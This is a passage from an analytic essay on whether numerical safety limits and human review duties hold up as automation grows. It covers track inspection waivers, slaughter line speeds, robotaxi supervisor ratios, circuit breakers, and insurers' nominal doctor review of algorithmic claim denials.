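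A derailment at Toronto's Union Station in February 2026 supports the railways' case that visual inspection of track isn't enough. Screws across nine consecutive ties were loose, missing or degraded, and the rail shifted about 3.5 centimetres. According to CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026), investigators found that visual inspections couldn't reliably show how firmly the screws were holding, and that testing the track's geometry only once a year made such damage hard to spot. Monthly tests would have had a better chance of catching the shift.

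But the Toronto case supports adding measurements, which railways can do without a waiver. Norfolk Southern (2025) told the regulator that combining machine measurement with fewer visual inspections than the rules require would bring significant safety benefits. The safety benefit of the measurements is easy to see. Cutting inspections mainly saves money, though it also keeps inspectors away from moving trains, and the railways say they could send those inspectors to riskier places.

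With fewer inspections, a fault that only an inspector can see lasts longer. If such faults appear at random and the inspector always spots them, they last 1.75 days on average with two evenly spaced inspections a week, and 3.5 days with one. Under the railways' original request, the average would have been more than seven days. If the inspector spots only some faults each time, all these averages rise, but halving the number of inspections still doubles the average. Whether this matters for safety depends on how quickly such faults become dangerous.

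### The first months of the waiver

CSX, one of the Class I railways, notified the regulator that it would start using the waiver on 1 July 2026. It planned to cover 40 subdivisions with about 4,516 miles of track, including most of its busy east coast corridor, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). If CSX treated all this track as one group, it could have 90 geometry defects in a monthly test, four of them severe, and still inspect once a week, though it would have to deal with each defect within a day.

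The waiver began to cover Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 2 August. Four trains derailed just west of the city in 2026, two of them after that date, on 11 August and 23 October. Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it hadn't reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only to supplement them. If so, fewer inspections can't have caused the two later derailments. For the same reason, the regulator won't accept data from a line like this as evidence that fewer inspections are safe.

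Norfolk Southern is doing there roughly what the union wants everywhere. Opponents of the waiver have also tried to make the old inspection frequency permanent. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* would write two visual inspections a week into federal law for main lines where trains run at Class 3 speeds or higher. That would prevent a regulator from waiving the requirement, but it would also keep the requirement in place if evidence later showed that one inspection a week was enough.

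### Erosion or updating?

The waiver looks more like a reasonable trial than a case of erosion, though the railways' original request would have been much harder to defend. Machines can find faults that people miss, so a rule from 1971 should be open to change. The regulator also refused the largest cut, tightened repair deadlines, and made the relief depend on the condition of the track.

The regulator plans to review the results after a year and decide whether to allow even fewer visual inspections. By then it will have plenty of data on geometry defects, which will probably have fallen, and few derailments. The danger is that it could cut inspections again because geometry defects had fallen, even though that measure can't detect the main risk of the cut.

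Derailments would be a better guide if the regulator separated them by cause. Suppose the lines under the waiver would have had 100 derailments from track faults without it, 40 from geometry and 60 from faults that only an inspector could see. If monthly measurements halve the first group and fewer inspections raise the second by a fifth, the total falls to 92, which the railways could call a success. With the same measurements and two inspections a week, the total would have been 80. The regulator would have to weigh the 12 derailments caused by cutting inspections against the wages saved.

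To find this out, the regulator needs to compare three groups of lines with similar traffic: those with only the old inspections, those with measurements and two inspections a week, and those with measurements and one. The comparison between the second and third groups tests the waiver. Norfolk Southern's line at Altoona could belong to the second group, and CSX's lines could belong to the third if CSX actually reduces its inspections. Railways choose which lines to put under the waiver and may pick those with the best track, so the regulator should also compare each line with its own earlier record.

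Smaller effects take more derailments to detect. With equal traffic in both groups and the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), it would take about 24 relevant derailments on the lines inspected twice a week to reveal a doubling in the other group. A 50% increase would take about 80, and a 20% increase about 430. One year of the waiver is unlikely to produce enough derailments to detect anything but a large effect. BNSF has operated under a similar waiver since February 2021, so the best place to start would be its derailments by cause, published alongside how often it actually inspected each line.

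## Are limits on speed and on machines per supervisor raised?

A numerical limit is easy to check, because an inspector can time a slaughter line or count the cars assigned to a remote worker. It is also easy to change, since a regulator only has to replace one number with another.

### Pork lines at 1,106 pigs an hour

In a large American pork plant, carcasses move along a chain past workers who cut them with knives and past inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. The standard limit is 1,106 pigs an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds.

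Such limits exist to give inspectors enough time. For cattle, the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) sets the maximum line speed according to the number of inspectors on the line. The inspector in charge can also order a slower speed if the plant presents carcasses badly or the animals' health requires closer inspection.

That list of reasons does not include workers being unable to keep up. FSIS says it has no legal power to regulate the safety of plant employees, which is OSHA's job. The inspectors' authority to stop the line therefore protects the meat. The speed limit did protect workers, but only as a side effect.

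Meatpackers had long wanted the speed limit on hog processing lifted, according to Food Processing's *Rule Change Lifts Hog Processing Limits* (2019). In October 2019 FSIS removed it for plants that joined a new inspection system, in which the plant's own employees sort out defective carcasses before the inspector sees them. These plants could choose their own speed as long as they kept contamination under control.

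The agency relied on a pilot at five plants that had set their own line speeds for years. But FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026) shows that these plants averaged an estimated 1,099 pigs an hour in 2013, slightly below the limit, and that the fastest ran at 1,295. Although the pilot was decent evidence about the new way of inspecting, it provided little about much faster lines.

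The United Food and Commercial Workers, the industry's main union, sued. In March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota struck down the removal of the limit because FSIS had asked for public comments on worker safety and then failed to consider them. The limit returned on 30 June 2021. The National Provisioner's *USDA directs pork line speeds to slow down effective June 30, 2021* (2021) reported that lines would have to slow from 1,450 pigs an hour to 1,106.

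A speed limit can be restored unusually quickly. A plant can slow its processing line overnight, whereas a railway that has dismissed its track inspectors needs months or years to replace them.

In November 2021 FSIS announced a voluntary trial in which plants could exceed the line-speed limit while collecting data on injuries. It gave waivers to six plants between March and August 2022, with new limits ranging from 1,206 to 1,450 pigs an hour. Those plants slaughtered about 19% of the country's market hogs in 2024. The waivers were due to end in January 2025, but FSIS extended them to May and then until it finishes writing a new rule.

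### What faster pork lines did to workers

The trial let researchers directly measure the same workplaces at two speeds, which is rare in these disputes. *Swine Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (Harris-Adamson, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 574 workers at the six plants. Each plant ran for several days at 1,106 pigs an hour and several days at its faster trial speed. The researchers scored each job on how forcefully and how often workers used their hands, and counted a score above 1.0 as a high risk of injury to muscles, tendons or nerves.

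At the faster speeds, 46% of the workers were at high risk. Risk rose significantly with speed at one plant, fell significantly at another, and did not change significantly at the other four. At one plant, 27% of workers moved from low to high risk when the line sped up, and 3% moved from high to low. At another plant with a similar trial speed, 9% moved from low to high and 24% from high to low.

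The number of pieces each worker handled per minute, called the *piece rate*, predicted risk better than the speed of the line. Each extra piece per minute raised the odds of being at high risk by 7%. If workers share a job equally:

piece rate = line speed per minute ÷ number of workers doing the job

At 1,106 pigs an hour, two workers sharing a cut handle 9.2 pigs a minute each. At 1,450 they handle 12.1, which raises the odds of high risk by about a fifth. A third worker would bring the rate down to 8.1, lower than before the line sped up. So a plant can run faster and become safer, though only one of the six did, and that plant had the lowest piece rates in most areas.

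Raising the line speed from 1,106 to 1,450 pigs an hour without raising the piece rate takes 31% more workers on each job. The plant then gets more pork from the same building and machines but doesn't save on labour per pig. A plant that speeds up without hiring saves on labour too, so cost pressure favours the more dangerous option.

The study also found that the odds of moderate to severe pain in the arms, hands or shoulders were 31% higher for every additional 100 pigs an hour. For a plant running 300 an hour faster, that would more than double the odds. This is weaker evidence than the injury scores because workers reported pain over the previous twelve months, so the figure mostly compares plants with each other, and six plants can differ in many ways besides speed. The result still deserves attention, but the summary of the study in FSIS's proposal leaves it out, while reporting that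 risk fell or didn't change at five of the six plants.

The lack of a significant change at four plants also doesn't show that speed had no effect there, because a few days of measurement on roughly a hundred workers per plant can easily miss a modest increase.

### Chicken lines from 140 to 175 birds a minute

The speed limit for chicken lines was also originally based on the inspector's time. Under the fastest of the older systems, four inspectors share a line of 140 birds a minute, so each has 1.7 seconds per bird. In 2014 FSIS introduced a system in which employees sort the birds first and one inspector at the end of the line looks at every carcass. That inspector has 0.43 seconds per bird at 140 birds a minute and would have 0.34 seconds at 175.

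FSIS had proposed a limit of 175 birds per minute, based on a pilot at 20 plants. After public comments, it set the limit at 140 until it knew how other plants would cope, but let the pilot plants continue at up to 175.

In 2017 the National Chicken Council, the producers' trade group, asked for waivers to let plants run at any speed at which they could control contamination. According to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), the agency denied the petition in January 2018 but said in the same reply that it would consider waivers for up to 175 birds a minute. The industry still got most of what it wanted, and by 2024 plants with waivers produced a third of the country's young chickens.

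A plant with a waiver had to run at least one line routinely at more than 140 birds per minute, because FSIS wanted data on fast lines. It also needed a good record on salmonella and no recent enforcement action. These conditions were sensible for a trial, but they make the results harder to generalise. A study of 97 plants in 2018 and 2019 found no significant increase in salmonella at plants with waivers. Since FSIS had picked those plants partly for their low salmonella, the comparison could have missed a small harmful effect of speed. Several of the plants with waivers also ran at only 140 to 160 birds per minute.

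The pork data have a similar gap. Inspectors found breaches of general sanitation rules in 0.73% of checks at the six trial plants, against 5.86% at traditional plants of similar size. But FSIS compared the two groups only for periods when the trial plants were allowed to exceed 1,106 hogs an hour. It left out the most useful comparison, the months between the court ruling and the first waiver, when the same plants had to run at the old limit.

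At 11 chicken plants, the researchers found no link between line speed and workers' risk of injury. The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds* reports that 81% of the workers evaluated were at high risk. About 40% reported work-related pain, and pain was no more common on faster lines. But each worker handled pieces at a similar rate at all the plants, which suggests that the faster plants had put more people on each job. The study therefore shows that a faster line need not be more dangerous if it has enough staff, but not what happens when a plant speeds up without adding workers.

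Both sides have overstated these findings. A union official told The New Lede that the two studies showed faster lines increase the risk of harm, but the chicken study didn't show that. The National Chicken Council's *Independent Study Finds No Correlation* reports the chicken result correctly and adds that hiring enough workers offsets a higher piece rate, but the industry's proposal for faster lines didn't require anyone to hire them.

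### The Agriculture Department's proposals of 2026

In February 2026 the department proposed to let every chicken plant in the newer inspection system run at 175 birds a minute, and to remove the speed limit again for pork plants in the equivalent system. It also proposed raising the turkey limit from 55 to 60 birds a minute, citing data from the only turkey plant with a waiver to run at that speed.

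The department says the changes will lower food prices and replace what it calls a "patchwork of waivers", according to Tulsa Today's *USDA Action To Lower Food Costs* (2026). The chicken producers add that foreign competitors already run their lines faster. FSIS estimates the pork proposal would produce about $263 million a year in benefits. All but $1.6 million of that would initially go to the industry, and shoppers would gain only if the companies passed on their savings.

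The Safe Food Coalition, a group of consumer organisations, objects in its *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) that the pork proposal removes the limit without adding safeguards and relies on a vague standard of "process control". The proposal keeps inspectors' power to slow the line and clarifies that they may use it at any point in the slaughter process. This partly answers the objection about food safety but does not address the one about injuries.

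The Minnesota Star Tribune's *USDA says pig, poultry workers have high injury risk* (2025) quotes the researchers' main recommendation, "increasing job-specific staffing or decreasing job-specific line speed". FSIS encourages plants to consider this but says it can't require it. The agency would also stop asking plants to attest each year that they monitor working conditions. A limit on pieces per worker would fit the evidence much better than a limit on line speed, but it would have to come from OSHA or a union contract.

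It may also become harder to find out how faster lines affect workers. On 17 March 2025, the day the department announced that it would write new rules, FSIS stopped requiring chicken plants to submit worker-safety data as a condition of their waivers. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Line speeds at poultry plants could surge under Trump, spurring safety concern* (2026), a lawyer for a workers' group in Georgia says calls about unsafe conditions have fallen drastically because immigrant workers are afraid to speak up. Harris-Adamson and colleagues had found that a third of the pork workers in pain didn't tell their employer. So if recorded injuries fall after the limits rise, that won't be good evidence that the work has become safer.

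### Automated driving at 60 and 130 km/h

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the conditions under which a car may steer, brake and accelerate by itself on a motorway while the driver does something else. When it took effect in January 2021, it allowed this only up to 60 km/h, which made the system useful mainly in traffic jams. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

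The driver remains the backup. If the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it signals the driver to take over and normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. In ten seconds a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. Braking distance rises with the square of the speed, so it is about 4.7 times as long at the higher limit. The driver has the same amount of time to look up and understand the situation, but the car has to detect trouble much further ahead.

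Manufacturers have raised speeds less than the rule allows. Mercedes-Benz, which sold one of the first approved systems, raised the system's top speed in Germany from 60 to 95 km/h. A higher legal limit doesn't necessarily lead to faster machines if the manufacturer is liable for what they do. So few cars have used these systems that there is little basis for comparing crashes before and after the change.

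### How many driverless cars can one person support?

A driverless taxi has no driver to alert, so the relevant number is how many cars share one remote worker. These figures are hard to compare because companies count different kinds of workers.

In November 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had about 1.5 operations workers per car. Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. These statements can all be true, since the operations workers also included people who did other jobs.

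One assistant for 20 cars will sometimes be too few, even if each car needs help only 3% of the time and the group therefore needs an average of 0.6 assistants. If the cars need help independently, two or more will need it at the same moment about 12% of the time. A company can reduce the waiting by pooling its assistants across the whole fleet, as long as the cars don't all get into difficulty together.

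Many machines sometimes need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said the outage had caused a spike in the cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff. In February 2026 it told Congress it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. If a tenth of the fleet needed help at once, each assistant would have about four cars waiting.

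Governments have taken different approaches to this number:

- China's transport ministry issued guidance in December 2023 that calls for at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet would need 1,000 people on duty.
- Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres, but it doesn't set a number of cars per supervisor.
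- California has relied on permits and a mandatory communication link to a remote operator rather than a fixed ratio.

Waymo's good crash record suggests that one supervisor for every three of its cars would be wasteful on ordinary days. It is much weaker evidence about days when many cars fail together, which is when the number of staff matters most.

A ratio also means little unless we know what the remote worker can do. Waymo says its assistants give advice. The car sends a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and continues to drive itself while it uses the answer. The German supervisor, by contrast, has the power to stop the car. An assistant who only answers questions can't catch an error that the car doesn't detect, however few cars each assistant handles.

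Cruise's accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows the difference. Another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her and stopped. The taxi's software then misclassified what had happened, and the car tried to pull over without first requesting human input, dragging her about six metres. Only a person who was already watching and able to hold the car still might have prevented the second injury, and they would have had a few seconds to act.

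### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. The employee could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals in front of them. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without an employee on board, and said it would gradually increase the share of cars operating this way.

No law required one monitor per car, so Tesla needed no waiver to remove them. Uber similarly removed the second operator from its cars before the Tempe crash, though Tesla was more careful in starting with only a few cars.

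Outsiders can't easily judge whether removing the monitors was justified, even if the company had good evidence for it. They would need to know how often monitors intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't. Tesla has also asked the federal road-safety regulator to keep the descriptions in its crash reports confidential.

### Reactor operators and shop assistants

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a minimum number of licensed operators for each plant. A site with one running reactor needs four, two of them with a senior licence. The commission didn't anticipate a plant with many small reactors and a single control room.

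NuScale, an American company, designed such a plant with up to 12 reactors. It first proposed six operators and later asked for three, after testing crews of that size in a simulator. In 2021 the commission accepted the three-person plan, which has one operator for every four reactors rather than four operators for each reactor.

The comparison is partly misleading because NuScale's reactors are much smaller, and the company designed them to shut down and cool themselves without an operator's help. If operators have less to do in an emergency, fewer may be enough. The commission also based its decision on tests of the whole crew with the actual control-room design, which is close to what Green recommends for algorithms. But no American utility has yet run one of these plants, so the evidence comes from simulators, where crews expect something to go wrong.

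By contrast, Long Beach, California, set a limit in 2025, when its council required food shops and pharmacies to have at least one employee for every three self-checkout machines and to keep a staffed till open. The grocery workers' union supported the rule as a protection against theft and violence, while the grocers' association opposed it.

A shop with six machines and one attendant could comply with the ratio by hiring a second attendant or by switching off three machines. Several supermarkets closed all their self-checkouts. Customers may have waited longer, though some of the work may have returned to cashiers. The closures show that a ratio limits machines as well as requiring people, and that the employer decides which to change. They don't show whether theft or violence fell.

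### A limit that regulators tightened

American stock markets stop trading when prices fall too far in a day. Regulators introduced these market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, to give traders time to find buyers and check their information. Trading stopped for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, and for two hours if it fell 400.

At the time, 250 points was about 12% of the index. By early 1997, share prices had risen so much that 250 points was less than 4%, which made the rule three times as strict without anyone changing it.

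The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in 1997. That October the market crossed both in one afternoon, and many traders complained that a fall of about 4.5% was too small to justify the first halt. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30%. This loosened the limits considerably, but it also fixed a defect in point thresholds, which represent smaller percentage falls as the index rises.

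On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9%, much of it within a few minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. The fall didn't reach the 10% needed to trigger the circuit breaker. Regulators responded by lowering the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%, measuring them on the broader S&P 500 index, and shortening the first two halts to 15 minutes. The new limits took effect in 2013. They halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time.

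That is fairly good evidence that the mechanism works, but not that it reduced losses, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts. A threshold can also be too tight. China introduced a circuit breaker with thresholds of 5% and 7% in January 2016, and it ended trading early on two of the first four days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before trading was halted, and the authorities suspended the rule within a week. A market-wide halt also doesn't deal with every failure, and it would not have stopped Knight Capital's router, because the market as a whole stayed fairly calm.

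The circuit breaker was easier to tighten than a line-speed limit because a halt applies to every trader at once, so no broker loses customers to a rival that keeps trading. The 2010 failure was also public and happened within minutes, while a meat cutter's wrist injury develops over years and may never appear in the company's records.

### Who produces the evidence, and which cases get noticed

Most of these changes depended on evidence from the companies that wanted them. Only plants with waivers could provide data on running at 175 birds a minute, and only NuScale had a simulator of its control room. The evidence may still be accurate, and outside researchers studied the injuries. But a regulator that waits for companies to supply evidence will get it mostly from those that expect to pass. The regulator could ask for more in return for a waiver, such as periods at the old limit for comparison,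 fixed staffing during part of the trial, and injury data for several years after the limit changes.

The cases may also overstate how often limits rise, because a limit attracts lawsuits and news stories when someone tries to change it. The recommended speed limit for a robot arm near a programmer, for example, gets no attention while it stays the same. There is also a bias in the other direction, since a company that quietly gives each remote worker ten more cars to supervise leaves no public record unless a law requires one. To find out how often limits rise, researchers would have to list all the numerical limits in force in some past year and trace each one, including those nobody has disputed since.

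## Does human review stay real when the volume grows?

A limit on machines per supervisor at least specifies the supervisor's workload, but most duties to review a machine's decisions don't specify how many one person may review. Suppose an insurer's software recommends a decision in 2,000 cases a day, and the law says a person must review each one. If the insurer has four reviewers who each work eight hours without a break, they have about 58 seconds per case. If the number of cases doubles and the insurer doesn't hire anyone, they have about 29 seconds per case.

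reviewers needed = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ minutes in a working day

If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly, an insurer needs 42 reviewers to get through 2,000 cases in an eight-hour day. An insurer with four reviewers can still accurately say that a person signs off every case, even though they don't have time to read each file properly.

### Signs of a nominal review

Time per case is the easiest sign to check, but an average can mislead. The four reviewers could spend 20 seconds on each of 1,900 routine cases and nearly 13 minutes on each of the other 100, which might be a sensible use of the day. Dividing the time unevenly is no defence when the average is so short that the reviewers can't have read much of any case.

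The *override rate*, the share of the machine's outputs that reviewers change, is as hard to interpret as the approval rate among Claude Code's users. Suppose reviewers change 1% of outputs. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and they correct exactly those cases, the review is perfect. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time and they correct only one error in 20, the override rate is also 1%, but 19% of decisions are still wrong after review. So nobody can tell from a low rate whether review is working without measuring the machine's errors independently. The laboratory findings on automation bias are a reason to be suspicious of a low rate, but they can't show whether reviewers at a particular company are missing errors.

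Penalties for disagreeing are more informative, because they affect what reviewers do even when they have enough time. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational to defer to the machine. A reviewer who rejects an output may have to write down the reasons, fall behind on other cases and explain the delay to a manager, but may never hear again about a wrong output they accepted.

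### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the US health insurer Cigna refused payment for certain tests and treatments. Its PxDx system compares each claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts a given test, and marks the claim for refusal if the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

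Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that period. Each month the company sent its doctors a scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

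Another document suggests why the review disappeared. In 2014 Cigna was considering adding a nerve test to the list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review, and expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. But former executives said that the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor can cost a few hundred dollars per refusal. At $200 each, these reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the refusals saved. Refusing the claims would have saved money only with little or no review, so strict enforcement of the review duty would probably have led Cigna to keep paying them.

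Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One who did was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. The internal appeal shows that a person can actually look at a case and still get it wrong.

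Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx was designed to speed up payment for routine tests and doesn't deny anyone care because it operates after treatment. In a later statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna said that PxDx isn't powered by AI or an algorithm, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it refuses a claim.

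Even software as simple as PxDx, which seems to be little more than a matching list, can make a review nominal. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, makes the better argument that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that everyone gains from lower health costs. If the list is accurate, a doctor's signature adds little, but that is a reason to show regulators the list's error rate and ask them to drop the requirement for a doctor's review, rather than to keep the signature without the review.

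### UnitedHealth's 1% target

While the problem at Cigna was mainly a lack of time, former staff at UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, described pressure not to disagree with an algorithm. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans replace Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with six million earlier ones and forecasts how many days the patient will need in a nursing home.

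The forecast was influential before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. In 2019 the forecast for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress or use the toilet without help. A federal judge ruled in her favour more than a year later.

In 2022 naviHealth's case managers had a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm forecast. In 2023 the company narrowed the target to less than 1%. Former case managers said they could be disciplined or fired for missing it, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her partly for missing the target and partly for filing documents late.

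The target applied to the total days for all of a case manager's patients. One case manager had 27 patients. If each were forecast to stay 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and 1% of that is 4.6 days. The nursing homes' association told Senate investigators about a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past the forecast discharge date. Staying those extra 16 days would exceed the 4.6-day allowance more than three times over, unless other patients left early.

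A target this tight is also hard to meet by good judgement alone. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but individual stays typically differ from them by eight days (the standard deviation). The average for 27 patients will then vary by chance by about a day and a half either way. A case manager who gets every decision right will exceed a 1% limit almost half the time, and can reliably stay within it only by sending some patients home early.

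UnitedHealth denied that it gives staff incentives to use the tool to refuse care. It said the tool is only a guide, and that medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson added that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, where luck would mostly average out, and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said that supervisors looked for the reasons when the target was missed, and that the company didn't apply it to individual patients. But STAT also obtained a presentation that tracked case managers against the target month by month.

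Review can be weak even when a doctor makes every final decision. The doctors rely on the files and recommendations that case managers prepare. If case managers are afraid to ask for more days, fewer doubtful cases reach a doctor with an argument for continuing care. In 2021, when staff complained that one doctor kept overruling their requests for longer stays, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it wasn't aware of this complaint and that it trains doctors to read every document.

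Nursing homes had long earned more by keeping patients longer than necessary, so the algorithm had a real problem to solve. Several former employees said the forecast was useful but blamed how the company used it.

### What the appeals show

Critics of nH Predict often say it has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, traces the figure to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, from which we can infer almost nothing about the other 9,980 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

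The US health department's inspector general provides better data in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which examined requests for admission to a nursing facility at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The reversal rate was 97% for appealed refusals by naviHealth, which handled half of all the requests.

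That is about 180 appeals and 171 reversals for every 1,000 refusals, so the insurers reversed at least 17% of their refusals. The share that was wrong could be far higher, since nobody rechecked the 820 that went unchallenged. It could also be somewhat lower, because an appeal may succeed on documents that were missing from the first review. These figures cover admission rather than length of stay, so they don't test nH Predict's forecasts. They do show that the first review was often unreliable, whether a person or a machine was mainly responsible.

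### The lawsuits so far

Patients have sued both companies, and neither case has reached trial. The main legal question is whether the insurers kept their written promises that doctors would decide.

In the Cigna case, a federal judge in California let part of the patients' lawsuit proceed on 31 March 2025. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition went forward. Cigna had argued that its doctors met the plan's requirement because they controlled PxDx. The judge replied that the plan's wording doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that three plaintiffs couldn't sue over PxDx because Cigna hadn't used it to refuse their claims. The ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did, because the judge was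 deciding whether the allegations, if true, would break the law.

Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the proposed timetable, the parties would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

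The UnitedHealth case also now rests on contract claims. The company's documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and in 2025 a judge in Minnesota let the claim that it broke this promise proceed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, going back to November 2017. The company must also produce documents about its internal AI Review Board and the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, but it doesn't have to hand over the algorithm's source code. The order cites a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the contractor and the software changed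 at the same time, the increase doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

This is the right evidence for judging whether review was real, but getting access to it took more than two years of litigation. Contractual promises are also easy to change. An insurer that loses such a case could rewrite its documents to say that software helps decide claims, unless a law forbids it.

### California's SB 1120 and Medicare's WISeR trial

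California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is such a law. It lets health insurers use software to help assess claims, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the patient's own history and the treating provider's recommendation. The software also may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients; nH Predict was criticized for something similar.

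A doctor who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds would break this law, since nobody can consider 50 histories in that time. But the law sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, so an inspector would need records of what the doctor opened. The law also wouldn't have covered the UnitedHealth patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans.

The federal government is bringing AI screening into traditional Medicare. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) program began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. Private technology companies use AI to check requests for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as some skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must make any decision to deny a request.

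Human review is much easier to staff when it is required only for refusals. If software approves 1,700 of the 2,000 cases, the four reviewers have 6.4 minutes for each of the other 300, instead of 58 seconds. Nobody then checks the approvals, but a wrong approval mostly costs money, while a wrong refusal can leave someone without treatment.

WISeR's payment terms are more worrying, because the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. If the share were 10%, refusing a $5,000 procedure would earn a company $500, and approving it would earn nothing. Medicare adjusts the payments according to the quality of the companies' work, which may offset some of this incentive. But the clinician who is supposed to check the machine still works for a company that earns more from refusals. Mitchell and colleagues recommended that overseers not benefit from approving a system's output.

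### How courts have read GDPR Article 22

European law addresses the same problem in Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Green objected that adding a token human reviewer can exempt a decision from such a rule. Two courts considered this loophole in 2023 and made it harder to use.

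The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April on Uber's closure of drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not accept it and called the human involvement hardly more than symbolic, because Uber hadn't shown that its staff had any real influence on the outcome. Uber said it was disappointed and that its process did include meaningful human review.

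In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only produces a score and that the bank decides whether to lend. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would be responsible for the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, since the bank could say its employee made it and SCHUFA could say the bank did.

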